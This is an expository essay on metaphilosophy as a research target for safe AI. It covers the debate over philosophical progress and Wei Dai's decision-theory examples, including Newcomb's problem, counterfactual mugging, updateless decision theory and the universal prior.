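# Metaphilosophy as a research target for safe advanced AI

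## What metaphilosophy studies, and why AI researchers took it up

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, what methods it uses, and how it makes or fails to make progress. It used to interest hardly anyone outside academic philosophy. Since 2010, a few people working on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have taken it up because they expect advanced AI systems to face questions that nobody has a method for answering, and to act on some answer anyway.

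One such question is whether an AI should keep a bargain that nothing enforces. Suppose two AIs share a limited resource and cannot communicate, but each can model the other well enough to predict what it will do. Both would gain if each took less than it could. The first AI might reason that it should take more, since its restraint cannot cause the other's and it gains by taking more whatever the other does. But the other AI acts on its prediction, so it will not hold back if it predicts that the first won't. Philosophers have argued for decades about a closely related puzzle, Newcomb's problem, without agreeing. An experiment could show which kind of agent ends up richer, but not whether that is the right test of a rational choice, which the two camps also dispute.

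### What philosophy is about, and how philosophers work

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphilosophy* starts from three questions: what philosophy is, what it is for, and how people should do it. Much of the recent debate is about whether philosophy makes progress.

The founders of analytic philosophy in the early twentieth century thought that philosophers should begin by analysing propositions. Many of their successors thought the job was conceptual analysis, so that asking what knowledge is means asking when the concept of knowledge applies. Some followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein went further and held that philosophical problems are confusions produced by language, and that they need a cure and have no answer. The main opponents of these views see philosophy as continuous with science. One of them, Timothy Williamson, considers it simply another science. *Philosophical Methodology*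 (2025), a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, defines this "anti-exceptionalism" as the view that philosophy is epistemologically standard. A discipline is epistemologically standard if it has standard goals regarding its topics, pursues them by standard methods and can reasonably expect some success.

The philosophical method that outsiders find strangest is the method of cases, which Cath (2011) lists first in *Metaphilosophy*. One person proposes a general claim, such as that knowledge is justified true belief, and another describes a case that tests it. For example, a woman glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, yet most people judge that she does not know the time, so the definition fails. The evidence is an intuition, a judgment about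 a case that rests on no explicit argument, and critics ask why anyone should trust it. Experimental philosophers have surveyed such judgments, and in what Cath lists as their negative program, they use the results to argue against using intuitions as evidence.

Philosophers usually go back and forth between cases and principles, hoping to reach a state called reflective equilibrium, in which the two fit together. For example, the principle that one should always do whatever leaves the most people alive agrees with the usual judgment that one should switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. But the principle also implies that a surgeon should kill a healthy visitor if the organs would save five patients, which nearly everyone finds repugnant. One can either add a clause to the principle that forbids using people as spare parts, or decide that the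 repugnance is a prejudice. One then repeats the process with other cases.

Two careful people who start from different judgments can reach different equilibria. János Tőzsér makes a related objection in *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge* (2023). He argues that if a theory fits my deepest convictions and nobody can refute it, I may say that it seems true in light of those convictions, but not yet that it is true.

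### The dispute over progress

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, grants that there is some progress and asks why there is so much less than in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. His yardstick is collective convergence to the truth on the big questions, such as the relation of mind to body, free will, the existence of God and the basic principles of morality. To measure convergence over a period, take the answer that dominates at the end and ask how far agreement on it has grown since the start. For agreement itself he suggests a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

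$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed across all pairs of respondents and all questions, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Full agreement gives 1.

Chalmers has no survey of philosophers from 1809 to compare with, so he relies on a single survey from 2009. That year he and David Bourget sent thirty questions to about 2,000 philosophers, mostly members of 99 leading departments, and some 47% replied. Only the view that there is an external world and we can know about it drew more than 80%. On 23 of the thirty questions, the leading view had less than 60%. Physicalism about the mind was favoured by 57% and moral realism by 56%, while in ethics 26% favoured deontology, 24% consequentialism and 18% virtue ethics. On Newcomb's problem, the two main answers drew 31% and 21%, and 47% gave some other answer, including people who did not know the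 problem.

A snapshot of philosophers' views can show that they disagree, but not that their disagreement has failed to shrink. To look at change over time, Chalmers compares two lists of problems. David Hilbert set mathematicians 23 problems in 1900, and by Chalmers's count about ten had clear solutions and seven more had partial ones. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems. The difference in progress is very large, though the comparison is a little unfair because Hilbert was choosing targets for research and Russell was introducing beginners to long-standing puzzles.

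Chalmers attributes persistent disagreement in philosophy to arguments whose premises can be denied. A mathematician who rejects an axiom, or a chemist who rejects a well-replicated observation, has to give up a lot, whereas a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject a premise and give up little. The result is what he calls sophisticated disagreement, in which each argument defeats a crude version of a view and its defenders respond with a subtler one. Arguments work best against specific claims, as the stopped-clock argument did against a definition of knowledge, and they almost never establish a positive answer to a big question. This leaves the question of why the premises are so deniable. Chalmers considers seven possible explanations, including that some questions have no true answer, that the parties talk past each other, and that evolution never selected for philosophical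 talent. He thinks all seven may be partly right but that together they still don't explain what is special about philosophical questions. He also leaves open whether humans are clever enough to answer them, and notes that if they aren't, they might build machines that are.

Dietrich (2011) had already taken the extreme position in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*. He imagines Aristotle at a modern university, where a physics lecture makes him faint but he follows everything in a metaphysics class and even corrects the professor. Dietrich adds that physicists don't need to read Einstein's 1905 papers, because the theory is true and newer textbooks explain it better, whereas philosophers still argue about what Frege and Wittgenstein meant. He grants that philosophers know slavery is wrong, but he credits activists and politicians with bringing that about and says philosophers still cannot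 agree on why it is wrong. He attributes the lack of progress to conflicting points of view, each of which makes a different answer look right. He says colleagues who see progress have anosognosia, the condition of patients who deny that they are ill. This diagnosis is a good joke, but it doesn't support his position. Chalmers's smaller examples also contradict the claim that there is no progress, since nearly all the philosophers who defended the definition of knowledge as justified true belief gave it up.

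The optimist in this debate, Daniel Stoljar, thinks that philosophers have solved big problems and failed to notice, because they mistake a topic for a question about it. Many famous problems, according to Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, consist of three claims that cannot all be true. One draws a boundary around what can be true or reasonable to believe, another puts something outside the boundary, and the last insists that the thing exists anyway. René Descartes's mind-body problem fits the pattern:

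- Every truth is a truth about extension in space, or follows from such truths.
- Truths about thought are not like that.
- There are truths about thought.

The boundary claim was a fair statement of materialism only because Descartes identified matter with extension. Later scientists and philosophers dropped that identification. Matter fills space, but its nature is an open question. Descartes's case against materialism therefore fails, which settles the problem as he posed it. Stoljar treats David Hume's attack on induction in the same way. Hume called it irrational to infer from the emeralds seen so far that all emeralds are green, but his argument depends on the assumption that a reasonable inference must be deductively valid, which almost no philosopher now accepts.

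The obvious objection is that a new problem replaces the old one. Stoljar replies that this happens in every field. A historian who shows what caused the Second World War has achieved something, even if people then ask what caused the First. Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, is unpersuaded and points to controversies in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science that he considers essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century.

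Stoljar seems right that philosophers have answered some old questions, and this is enough to refute Dietrich. But someone who must act on an answer to an open question, such as whether a particular machine is conscious, gains little from the defeat of Descartes's version of materialism. For that person Chalmers's measure is the relevant one, and philosophy's record on it is poor. Trust is also an issue. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that philosophers divide up their labour as scientists do, as though they relied on one another's findings, while many doubt that anybody should settle a philosophical question on an expert's word. An AI that announced an answer to such a question would be asking people to rely on its word in this way.

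### Questions that leave philosophy

A standard defence of philosophy's record is that once somebody finds a reliable way to answer a philosophical question, people stop calling it philosophy. Physics was once "natural philosophy", and economics grew out of moral philosophy. On this account, philosophy looks unproductive because only the unsolved questions still count as philosophy. Commenters debated this defence at length under Wei Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), the blog post that brought metaphilosophy into AI safety, and the two cases they knew best led to different conclusions.

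The history of logic supports the defence. One commenter observed that much of logic had become a branch of mathematics by about 1930. Philosophers kept the awkward parts, such as reasoning about time, possibility and knowledge. Around 1960 Saul Kripke gave these a rigorous basis too, which computer scientists now use.

Psychology only partly supports the view that questions leave philosophy once they are solved. In the late nineteenth century, Wilhelm Wundt was running controlled experiments, while William James's textbook still mixed laboratory results with arguments about souls. The experimental side became a science, and psychologists took up the questions their methods could address. But, as Chalmers points out, they have done little to settle how mind relates to body, which was the big question before then. Chalmers also objects that even if solved questions always leave philosophy,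 this doesn't explain why these particular questions have stayed.

### Dai's distinction

Dai came to metaphilosophy from the philosophy of science, by way of probability and decision theory. He defines philosophy as work on confusing problems that still lack a usable, explicitly understood method, so we attack them with whatever poorly understood methods we have. Metaphilosophy tries to help by understanding those methods. That could mean finding out what philosophical problems have in common besides the lack of a method, or finding an explicit method for a few of them. Most ambitiously, it could mean explaining what humans do when they make slow progress on a problem they could not state clearly at first. Dai allows that no fully general method may exist.

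Dai uses "solving" metaphilosophy to mean understanding philosophical reasoning at least as well as we now understand mathematical reasoning. Mathematicians can say exactly what a proof is, and axiomatic set theory gives them a common foundation for nearly all of their proofs. Empirical science has an idealised counterpart in Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates on the data. Dai concedes that both accounts are incomplete, but philosophy has no comparable account. The 2010 post aimed to learn what philosophy is, how we practise it, and how to program an AI to do it. A programmer with a solution would know what to build, but the solution would not itself settle questions such as free will, just as a definition of proof does not prove a given conjecture.

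Dai's best evidence that there is something to understand about how people do philosophy comes from the same post. Foragers faced no evolutionary pressure to be good at philosophy, yet their descendants went from having no concept of probability to a mathematical theory of rational belief, and then began to find faults in the theory. A machine hard-wired with that theory could not have found those faults, so the humans were doing more than applying it.

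A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) objected that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up at "metaphilosophy", and that a category containing everything is usually a sign of confusion. The commenter added that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai had already considered that possibility and wished more people would study it. Another participant countered that if no method is objectively right, humans should decide which methods they endorse before handing the work to agents smarter than themselves, since those agents could not discover the answer for them.

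### Some terms from AI research

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want from them. Intent alignment is the narrower goal of making a system try to do what its user or developer intends. This leaves an important gap, because the person the AI is trying to serve may have no idea what the right answer is. The AI with the bargain to keep faces this problem if its owners have never thought about bargains between agents that can predict each other.

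An AI facing a philosophical question could ask its overseers. A corrigible AI accepts correction and leaves final decisions to them. This guards against an AI forcing its own mistaken philosophy on everybody, but it also returns the question to people who lack a method for answering it and may have to answer quickly.

People's judgment may be weakest in cases unlike those they have learned from, which AI researchers call out-of-distribution. For example, we formed our idea of personal survival in a world where bodies are not scanned, destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 36% said that a traveller would survive this process, 31% said that the traveller would die, and the rest gave some other answer. Advanced technology could make many such cases real.

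A verifiable domain is a field, such as mathematics or forecasting, where people can check an answer by proof, by experiment or against the eventual outcome. Developers can train an AI in a verifiable domain by rewarding correct answers. In philosophy, they mostly have to reward answers that a judge likes, and the judge may be wrong.

### From a blog post to a wider discussion

Dai published *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI risk. He argued that the builders of a safe AI would have to solve either most of the outstanding problems in philosophy or metaphilosophy itself, and within decades. He was not optimistic, but he thought metaphilosophy looked slightly easier, or at least that people had put less effort into it. Few others took up the topic. *Meta-Philosophy*, the forum's index page for it, lists fewer than forty posts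 up to the end of October 2024, nine of them by Dai and several unrelated to AI. In September 2023 he asked in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* why almost nobody else was working on this even as general AI drew near. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and no guest had mentioned it. He also described the positions of four unnamed acquaintances. One expected the first aligned AI to gain a big lead, produce digital copies of human minds and defer to them on philosophy. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up. A third kept metaphilosophy at the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it important and neglected but was better suited to working on intent alignment.

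The sceptical commenter of 2023 gave practical reasons for the neglect. AI might kill everyone within years, so regulation and basic safety came first; the field had no institutions or funding; and the topic sounds bizarre to outsiders. The commenter also argued that people reason badly in long abstract chains without feedback from the world, and would learn more philosophy by building a company. Dai asked which philosophical questions building a company had ever resolved. On urgency, he replied that, from a selfish point of view, he feared surviving under a badly directed superintelligence more than extinction. Some funding followed in April 2024, when an essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy offered $25,000 in prizes. The discussion widened in 2025 and 2026. By the spring of 2026, LessWrong contributors were debating whether philosophy differs enough from the sciences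 for AI's progress in it to lag, and others had connected the subject to the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a July 2026 post that links to Dai's first one, received 246 points. The 2010 post received 56, when the forum was much smaller.

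## Decision theory as an example of philosophical progress

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai's main example of philosophical progress is the history of probability and decision theory. Most of the steps are mathematical, so numerical examples can show what each added and where it fails.

### From gambles to the universal prior

In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how two gamblers should divide the stakes of a game they have to abandon. Their answer depends on a quantity that mathematicians now call expected value. For a gamble that pays $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, it is

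$$E = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

A ticket with one chance in four of winning $100 therefore has an expected value of $25. But expected value can be a poor guide to what a gamble is worth to someone. Suppose a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected value is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that this is because an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have. If the usefulness of a prize grows with the logarithm of its size, the game is worth the same as a guaranteed $4.

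Most uncertain events lack the fairly obvious probabilities of dice rolls. On the subjective view, the probability of rain tomorrow is a person's degree of belief that it will rain, which their bets reveal. Someone with a degree of belief of 0.3 will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If they would also pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry, a bookmaker can sell them both tickets and keep 10 cents whatever the weather. This is one argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

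Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018) credit Thomas Bayes, in 1763, with both subjective probabilities and the idea of updating them. Bayes' rule for a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$ is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a coin has two heads and a 99% chance that it is fair. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. A two-headed coin always does this and a fair one does it once in 1,024 tries, so the probability of two heads rises from 1% to about 91%. Because Bayes' theorem multiplies by the prior $P(H)$, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, however much evidence comes in.

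Expected utility joins these ideas together. For an act $a$ and possible states of the world $s$, it is

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where $u(a,s)$ measures how much the agent values the result. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954, started from conditions on preferences, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They proved that a person who meets the conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Gilboa and colleagues think there were good reasons for optimism in the 1950s, when the field seemed to have a general-purpose theory that could both describe people's choices and advise them.

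That theory doesn't settle which probabilities to start from. Solomonoff induction answers this with the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Imagine a general-purpose computer $U$ that reads its program one bit at a time, and let coin tosses supply the bits. The universal prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\,=\,x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

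The sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. A string of a million 1s has a fairly high probability because a short program can print it, while a typical record of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than itself. To predict the next bit, the agent drops every program whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

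No real computer could calculate $M$ exactly, because that would require knowing what every program eventually prints. Still, a universal prior, Bayes' rule and a utility function together seemed to define an ideal agent and leave only engineering problems.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem that Robert Nozick brought to philosophers' attention in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. Before the player chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they expect the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if they expect the player to take both.

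| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A player's choice is strong evidence of what the predictor did. Using the probabilities conditional on each choice, the expected winnings in dollars are

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{two boxes: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

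Evidential decision theorists conclude that the player should take one box. With these prizes, their conclusion holds for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

Causal decision theorists answer that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. If the box is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 instead of nothing. So taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever probability the player gives to a full box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the view as requiring that the probabilities in an expected utility depend on the act causally and not merely as evidence. This looks right in less exotic cases. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking would be evidence of having the gene, but abstaining wouldn't remove it, so a person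 who enjoys smoking has no reason to stop.

The formula for expected utility was ambiguous. Its $P(s)$ could mean the conditional probability of a state given that one performs the act, or the causal probability that the act would bring the state about. The two usually agree, which may be why the difference went unnoticed for so long, but they differ wherever people can predict one another. The bargain between two AIs that share a resource is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where taking less is cooperating and taking more is defecting. If the players are likely to act alike, conditional probabilities favour cooperating, but as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, causal probabilities favour defecting.

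One-boxers challenge two-boxers to explain why, if two-boxing is rational, two-boxers end up poorer. Two-boxers usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a two-boxer who found the opaque box empty would have left with nothing by taking only that box. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees that evidential agents tend to end up far richer in Newcomb problems but doesn't think this vindicates evidential decision theory, because their success doesn't generalise to other problems.

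*Newcomb's Problem*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, recalls that almost everybody Nozick asked about the problem thought the answer was obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was. Philosophers were still divided when Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 714 of them skipped Newcomb's problem or didn't know it well enough to answer. Of the remaining 1,071, 39% favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and 31% gave some other answer. The difference from the 2009 results can't be read as a trend, because the newer survey covered a wider population and these percentages leave out people who didn't know the problem.

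Specialists are much less divided. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post that breaks the figures down by field. The post describes the specialists as astonishingly wrong. It found that, among philosophers at leading departments, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers only in ancient philosophy and aesthetics, which had 17 and 14 respondents, so chance could easily explain both results. Decision theorists on LessWrong also mostly favour one box, which is harder to explain away because both they and the specialists surveyed have thought about the problem more than almost anyone.

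Philosophers have failed on Newcomb's problem by Chalmers's standard of convergence on the truth. But both camps now distinguish the evidence an act provides about an outcome from the act's causal influence on it, and neither wants to give up that distinction. Earlier theorists saw only one quantity in the expected utility formula.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a problem that, unlike Newcomb's problem, challenges how agents use Bayes' rule. Omega, an honest being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have handed over the $100 on tails. The player learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

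Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth, in dollars,

$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the player now knows that the coin came up tails. Paying loses $100 and gains nothing, since Omega will never return and the $10,000 belongs to a course of events that didn't happen. A player who had known in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, which would have made paying the sensible thing to do. Nesov's timing rules this out.

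Causal and evidential decision theorists will both refuse to pay if they update on the result of the toss and then pick the best act. Unlike in the earlier cases, evidential agents do not come out ahead here. One commenter on Nesov's post defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and that Omega had announced it would have given you $10,000, but had worked out that you would have refused to pay it $100. Anyone who heard this would wish to be the kind of person who pays, and that kind of person pays when the coin lands tails.

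Another commenter proposed a more everyday version. While you are out, a neighbour spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery. One of the two will win $10,000. Yours loses, and the neighbour asks for the money back. Most people would feel they owed it. Others objected that you will meet the neighbour again, and that the story doesn't make your chance of winning depend on your willingness to repay, so the feeling of debt may have another source.

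A more awkward objection is that for every being that rewards payers, we can imagine another that rewards refusers. Suppose this second being gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If *p* is the chance of meeting it instead of Omega, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better as long as *p* is below about 33%. The case for paying therefore depends on what the player should have expected before meeting either being, which Nesov's story doesn't specify. A defender can reply that a player facing Omega has good reason to think that Omega is the more common of the two, but it is odd for an updateless theorist to appeal to what the player has just seen.

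Dai's proposal, updateless decision theory, is for the agent to choose a whole policy by its prior expectations and then carry it out. In symbols,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_w P(w)\,u(w,\pi)$$

Here $w$ is a possible world, $P(w)$ is its probability before any observations, and a policy $\pi$ assigns an act to everything the agent might observe. A policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, but observations never change the weights the agent gives to possible worlds. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the agent as being all of its copies at once until it learns which one it is. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice affects both the heads world and the tails world, which have equal weight, so it pays. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box, since the predictor's forecast depends on the same policy as the act. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference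 page, describes the theory's handling of consequences as closer to evidential than to causal decision theory.

Dai's post comes close to calling this a refutation of Bayesian updating, which is a stretch. The player who sees tails should certainly believe that the coin landed tails. Some of Dai's commenters made this point and suggested that the player had updated wrongly, or on the wrong thing, when choosing what to do. The fault is in the step from a correct belief to an act, and it is a fault only if you accept that a good policy obliges you to carry it out even once you know that it has cost you money. Someone who cares only about what happens in the actual world can reasonably refuse.

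### A box that answers uncomputable questions

Dai's case against the universal prior starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone finds a black box that seems to do this. They feed it one program after another, and every answer they can check is right. A sensible person would start with a very low but nonzero probability that the box can answer every such question, and would raise it as the correct answers accumulated.

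An agent with the universal prior can't do this. Its hypotheses are programs, and no program behaves as the box would. The hypothesis that the box is genuine therefore starts with zero weight, and by Bayes' rule it stays at zero forever.

Several commenters replied that this does less harm than it seems to. The agent never observes an uncomputable function. It observes a finite list of answers, and some program prints any finite list. Moreover, if a human brain does nothing that a computer couldn't in principle imitate, then a program that predicts as the human does is already among the agent's hypotheses. For any computable predictor $\mu$,

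$$M(x) \geq 2^{-k}\,\mu(x)$$

where $k$ is, up to a constant, the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$. Now score each predictor by how surprised it is, charging one bit whenever something happens to which it gave a probability of one half, two bits for a quarter, and so on. The inequality guarantees that the agent's total charge never exceeds the human's by more than $k$ bits, however many questions they put to the box. Averaged over enough questions, the difference disappears. If the human learns that programs do stop when the box has said so, the agent comes to predict this too.

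This reply successfully rebuts the idea that a working box would keep astonishing the agent, but it has two limits. First, the constant may be enormous. If the shortest program that reasons like a particular human takes a billion bits, the inequality gives no useful bound for the first million yes-or-no answers, since guessing them by coin toss would give a loss of only a million bits. (A much shorter program might capture the relevant part of human reasoning, so the real gap could be small.) Second, an agent can predict what it will see without having a view of what is there. No finite series of observations can confirm that a program runs for ever. An agent that cares only about its own observations therefore loses nothing by lacking the hypothesis of a genuine box, but an agent that cares whether certain programs really run for ever has no hypothesis on which the box is right about all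 of them.

The agent can give some weight to the possibility that the box is a very good imitation, such as one that searches every proof up to some astronomical length in some formal system, and answers yes if it finds a proof that the given program stops. A commenter showed how to detect such an imitation. The tester writes a program that searches the same proofs for one showing that this very program stops. If it finds one, it runs forever, and otherwise it stops. Provided that the system proves only truths, no such proof can exist, so the program stops. The imitation finds no proof and answers no, whereas a genuine box answers yes. The tester doesn't need to run the program, but does need to guess the imitation's formal system or a stronger one. A box that passes every test people devise might therefore still be an imitation they hadn't considered.

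So a human who decides that the box is genuine has not ruled out the alternatives. The human prefers the simpler explanation, and "it gives the right answer" is simpler than any particular scheme of proofs. The universal prior also favours simplicity, but it measures only the simplicity of programs, and "it gives the right answer" isn't a program. An obvious fix is to let hypotheses be sentences in a richer logical language instead of programs. One participant replied by citing Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. A box that decided every sentence of the new language would have no finite description in that language, so the new prior would also give it zero probability.

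Critics thought this regress counted against the argument. If every formal prior has such a hole, they said, then having one is no reason to prefer another prior, and one has to stop somewhere. One critic asked what reason there was, apart from intuition, to think the human would be right about the box and the universal prior wrong. Nobody has found such a box, so the example is weak evidence that the universal prior would cause an agent practical trouble. But it does make Dai's narrower point that people can consider a possibility that a supposedly universal theory of belief leaves out.

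### What Dai infers

Dai concludes that a mind can be highly intelligent and still be incapable of philosophy. An expected utility maximiser with unlimited computing power, a universal prior and Bayes' rule would outperform any human at nearly every prediction and planning task, but it could not question its prior or the way it updates.

An agent that updates can, however, foresee some, but not all, of the drawbacks of updating. If it expects to meet Omega next week, it can work out today that it would do better as the sort of agent that pays, and can bind itself or rewrite its own program. But if the coin has already landed, it sees no reason to pay.

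One commenter suspected that calling the agent wrong assumes it has human goals. If it loses money betting on a sequence that no program can generate, it may not want money. Another replied that an agent which loses because it expects the wrong sequence has made a factual mistake, whatever it wants. That seems right for the universal prior, but it doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, where the agent that refuses to pay has made no factual mistake. Dai asked whether such failings are objective and left the question open.

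Humans found these faults, but nobody can describe how. They seemed to use the method of cases, but people sometimes keep a theory that conflicts with their judgment of a case. Most academic decision theorists keep causal reasoning and accept that it leaves them poorer in Newcomb's problem, whereas Dai and his colleagues treat the same result as a sign that the reasoning is faulty. Neither side has a rule for when a strange case should overturn a theory. If a mind can be blind to a fault in its own foundations, humans may have faults that no human will ever notice.

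Other commenters doubted that decision theory was an example of progress at all. One participant thought philosophers almost all agreed on Bayesian updating and expected utility, while another guessed from conversations that about 80% of professional philosophers weren't familiar with either. A graduate student in philosophy said more carefully that few epistemologists reject numerical degrees of belief, but few have used them to settle any of epistemology's older debates. The mathematics itself isn't in doubt, though, and people could not have stated these disagreements before they had a concept of probability.

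Dai calls the puzzle the "unreasonable effectiveness of philosophy", after the physicist Eugene Wigner's phrase about mathematics in the natural sciences. He offers three possible explanations and doesn't know how to tell which is right.

- Almost any mind can do philosophy, and utility maximisers are a freakish exception.
- Evolution produced the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else.
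- The ability is rare, evolution seldom produces it, and humans were lucky.

A commenter mocked the puzzle by rewriting Dai's post with astronomy in place of philosophy, asking how foragers' descendants could have learned so much about galaxies when seeing distant stars had no survival value. The parody is also a decent argument for the second explanation, since eyes that can spot a predator at dusk can also see stars, and people built telescopes later. Other commenters suggested that philosophical ability might originally have been used for telling stories, winning political arguments, or persuading others and resisting their persuasion, but they offered no way to test these ideas.

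Eight years later another commenter combined the first two explanations. In this view, humans have an urge to find simple approximations. When they apply it to their own decisions, they get many narrow rules, such as that chocolate is usually nice, and a few very general ones, which we call philosophy. A creature that made decisions differently but had the same urge to simplify would also do philosophy, but would arrive at different ideas. This explanation is attractive because it needs no special faculty. However, it does less to explain how people came to reject a general rule that already fitted most of their decisions, which is the part of Dai's example that a utility maximiser can't match.

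### Why decision theory remains unsolved

Updateless decision theory once looked like the next step in this progress. Dai arrived at it while thinking about anthropic reasoning, which concerns what an agent should believe when it doesn't know which of several observers or copies it is. The theory seemed to solve that problem as well as Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and cooperation between near-identical agents. By September 2023, when he wrote *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he was no longer sure that it was even on the right track. He listed seven problems that he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would, before he mostly moved on to metaphilosophy, and he knew of no definitive solution to any of them.

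The most damaging problem for updateless decision theory arises in a mixed population. Suppose that 90% of agents are updateless and 10% are causal, that nobody can tell which is which, and that random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. The updateless agents reason that they will all make the same choice, so cooperating would earn them 2.7 on average and defecting would earn 1. They therefore cooperate, while the causal agents defect and average 4.6. A causal agent in this population would not want to become updateless. This removes a major argument for the theory, which is that other kinds of agents would want to adopt it.

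One commenter thought this was only an advantage of belonging to the smaller group, since the larger group cooperates for its members' benefit and the smaller one exploits it. Dai answered that the situation isn't symmetrical, because a lone updateless agent among causal agents does no better than they do. The result therefore seems to depend at least partly on the decision theories.

Anthropic reasoning is also unsettled. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads? *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that of 429 philosophers, 28% answered one third, 19% answered one half and 40% were undecided. As an updateless agent, she would skip this question and decide which bets to accept. If she cares about her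 total winnings over all wakings, she should bet as though the chance of heads were one third, and if she cares about her average winnings per waking, as though it were one half. The apparent disagreement about probability then becomes a difference in preferences. Dai wonders whether that is correct and, if so, where such preferences are supposed to come from.

The theory also assumes that agents have no indexical values, which are values that refer to the agent itself, such as wanting this particular person to be happy. This assumption avoids a conflict, because an agent with such values may want one thing before it is copied and another afterwards. But humans seem to have indexical values. The theory further assumes that an agent can read its own source code and so work out which other agents will choose as it does, which humans can't do.

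The remaining problems concern reasoning about other reasoners. An updateless agent has to consider what would follow if a fixed program output something that it does not in fact output, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of this. Agents that can predict one another also have a reason to commit before they learn what the others have committed to, but an agent that commits before it has thought much does so in ignorance. Dai adds that game theory in general becomes more confusing for such agents than for causal ones.

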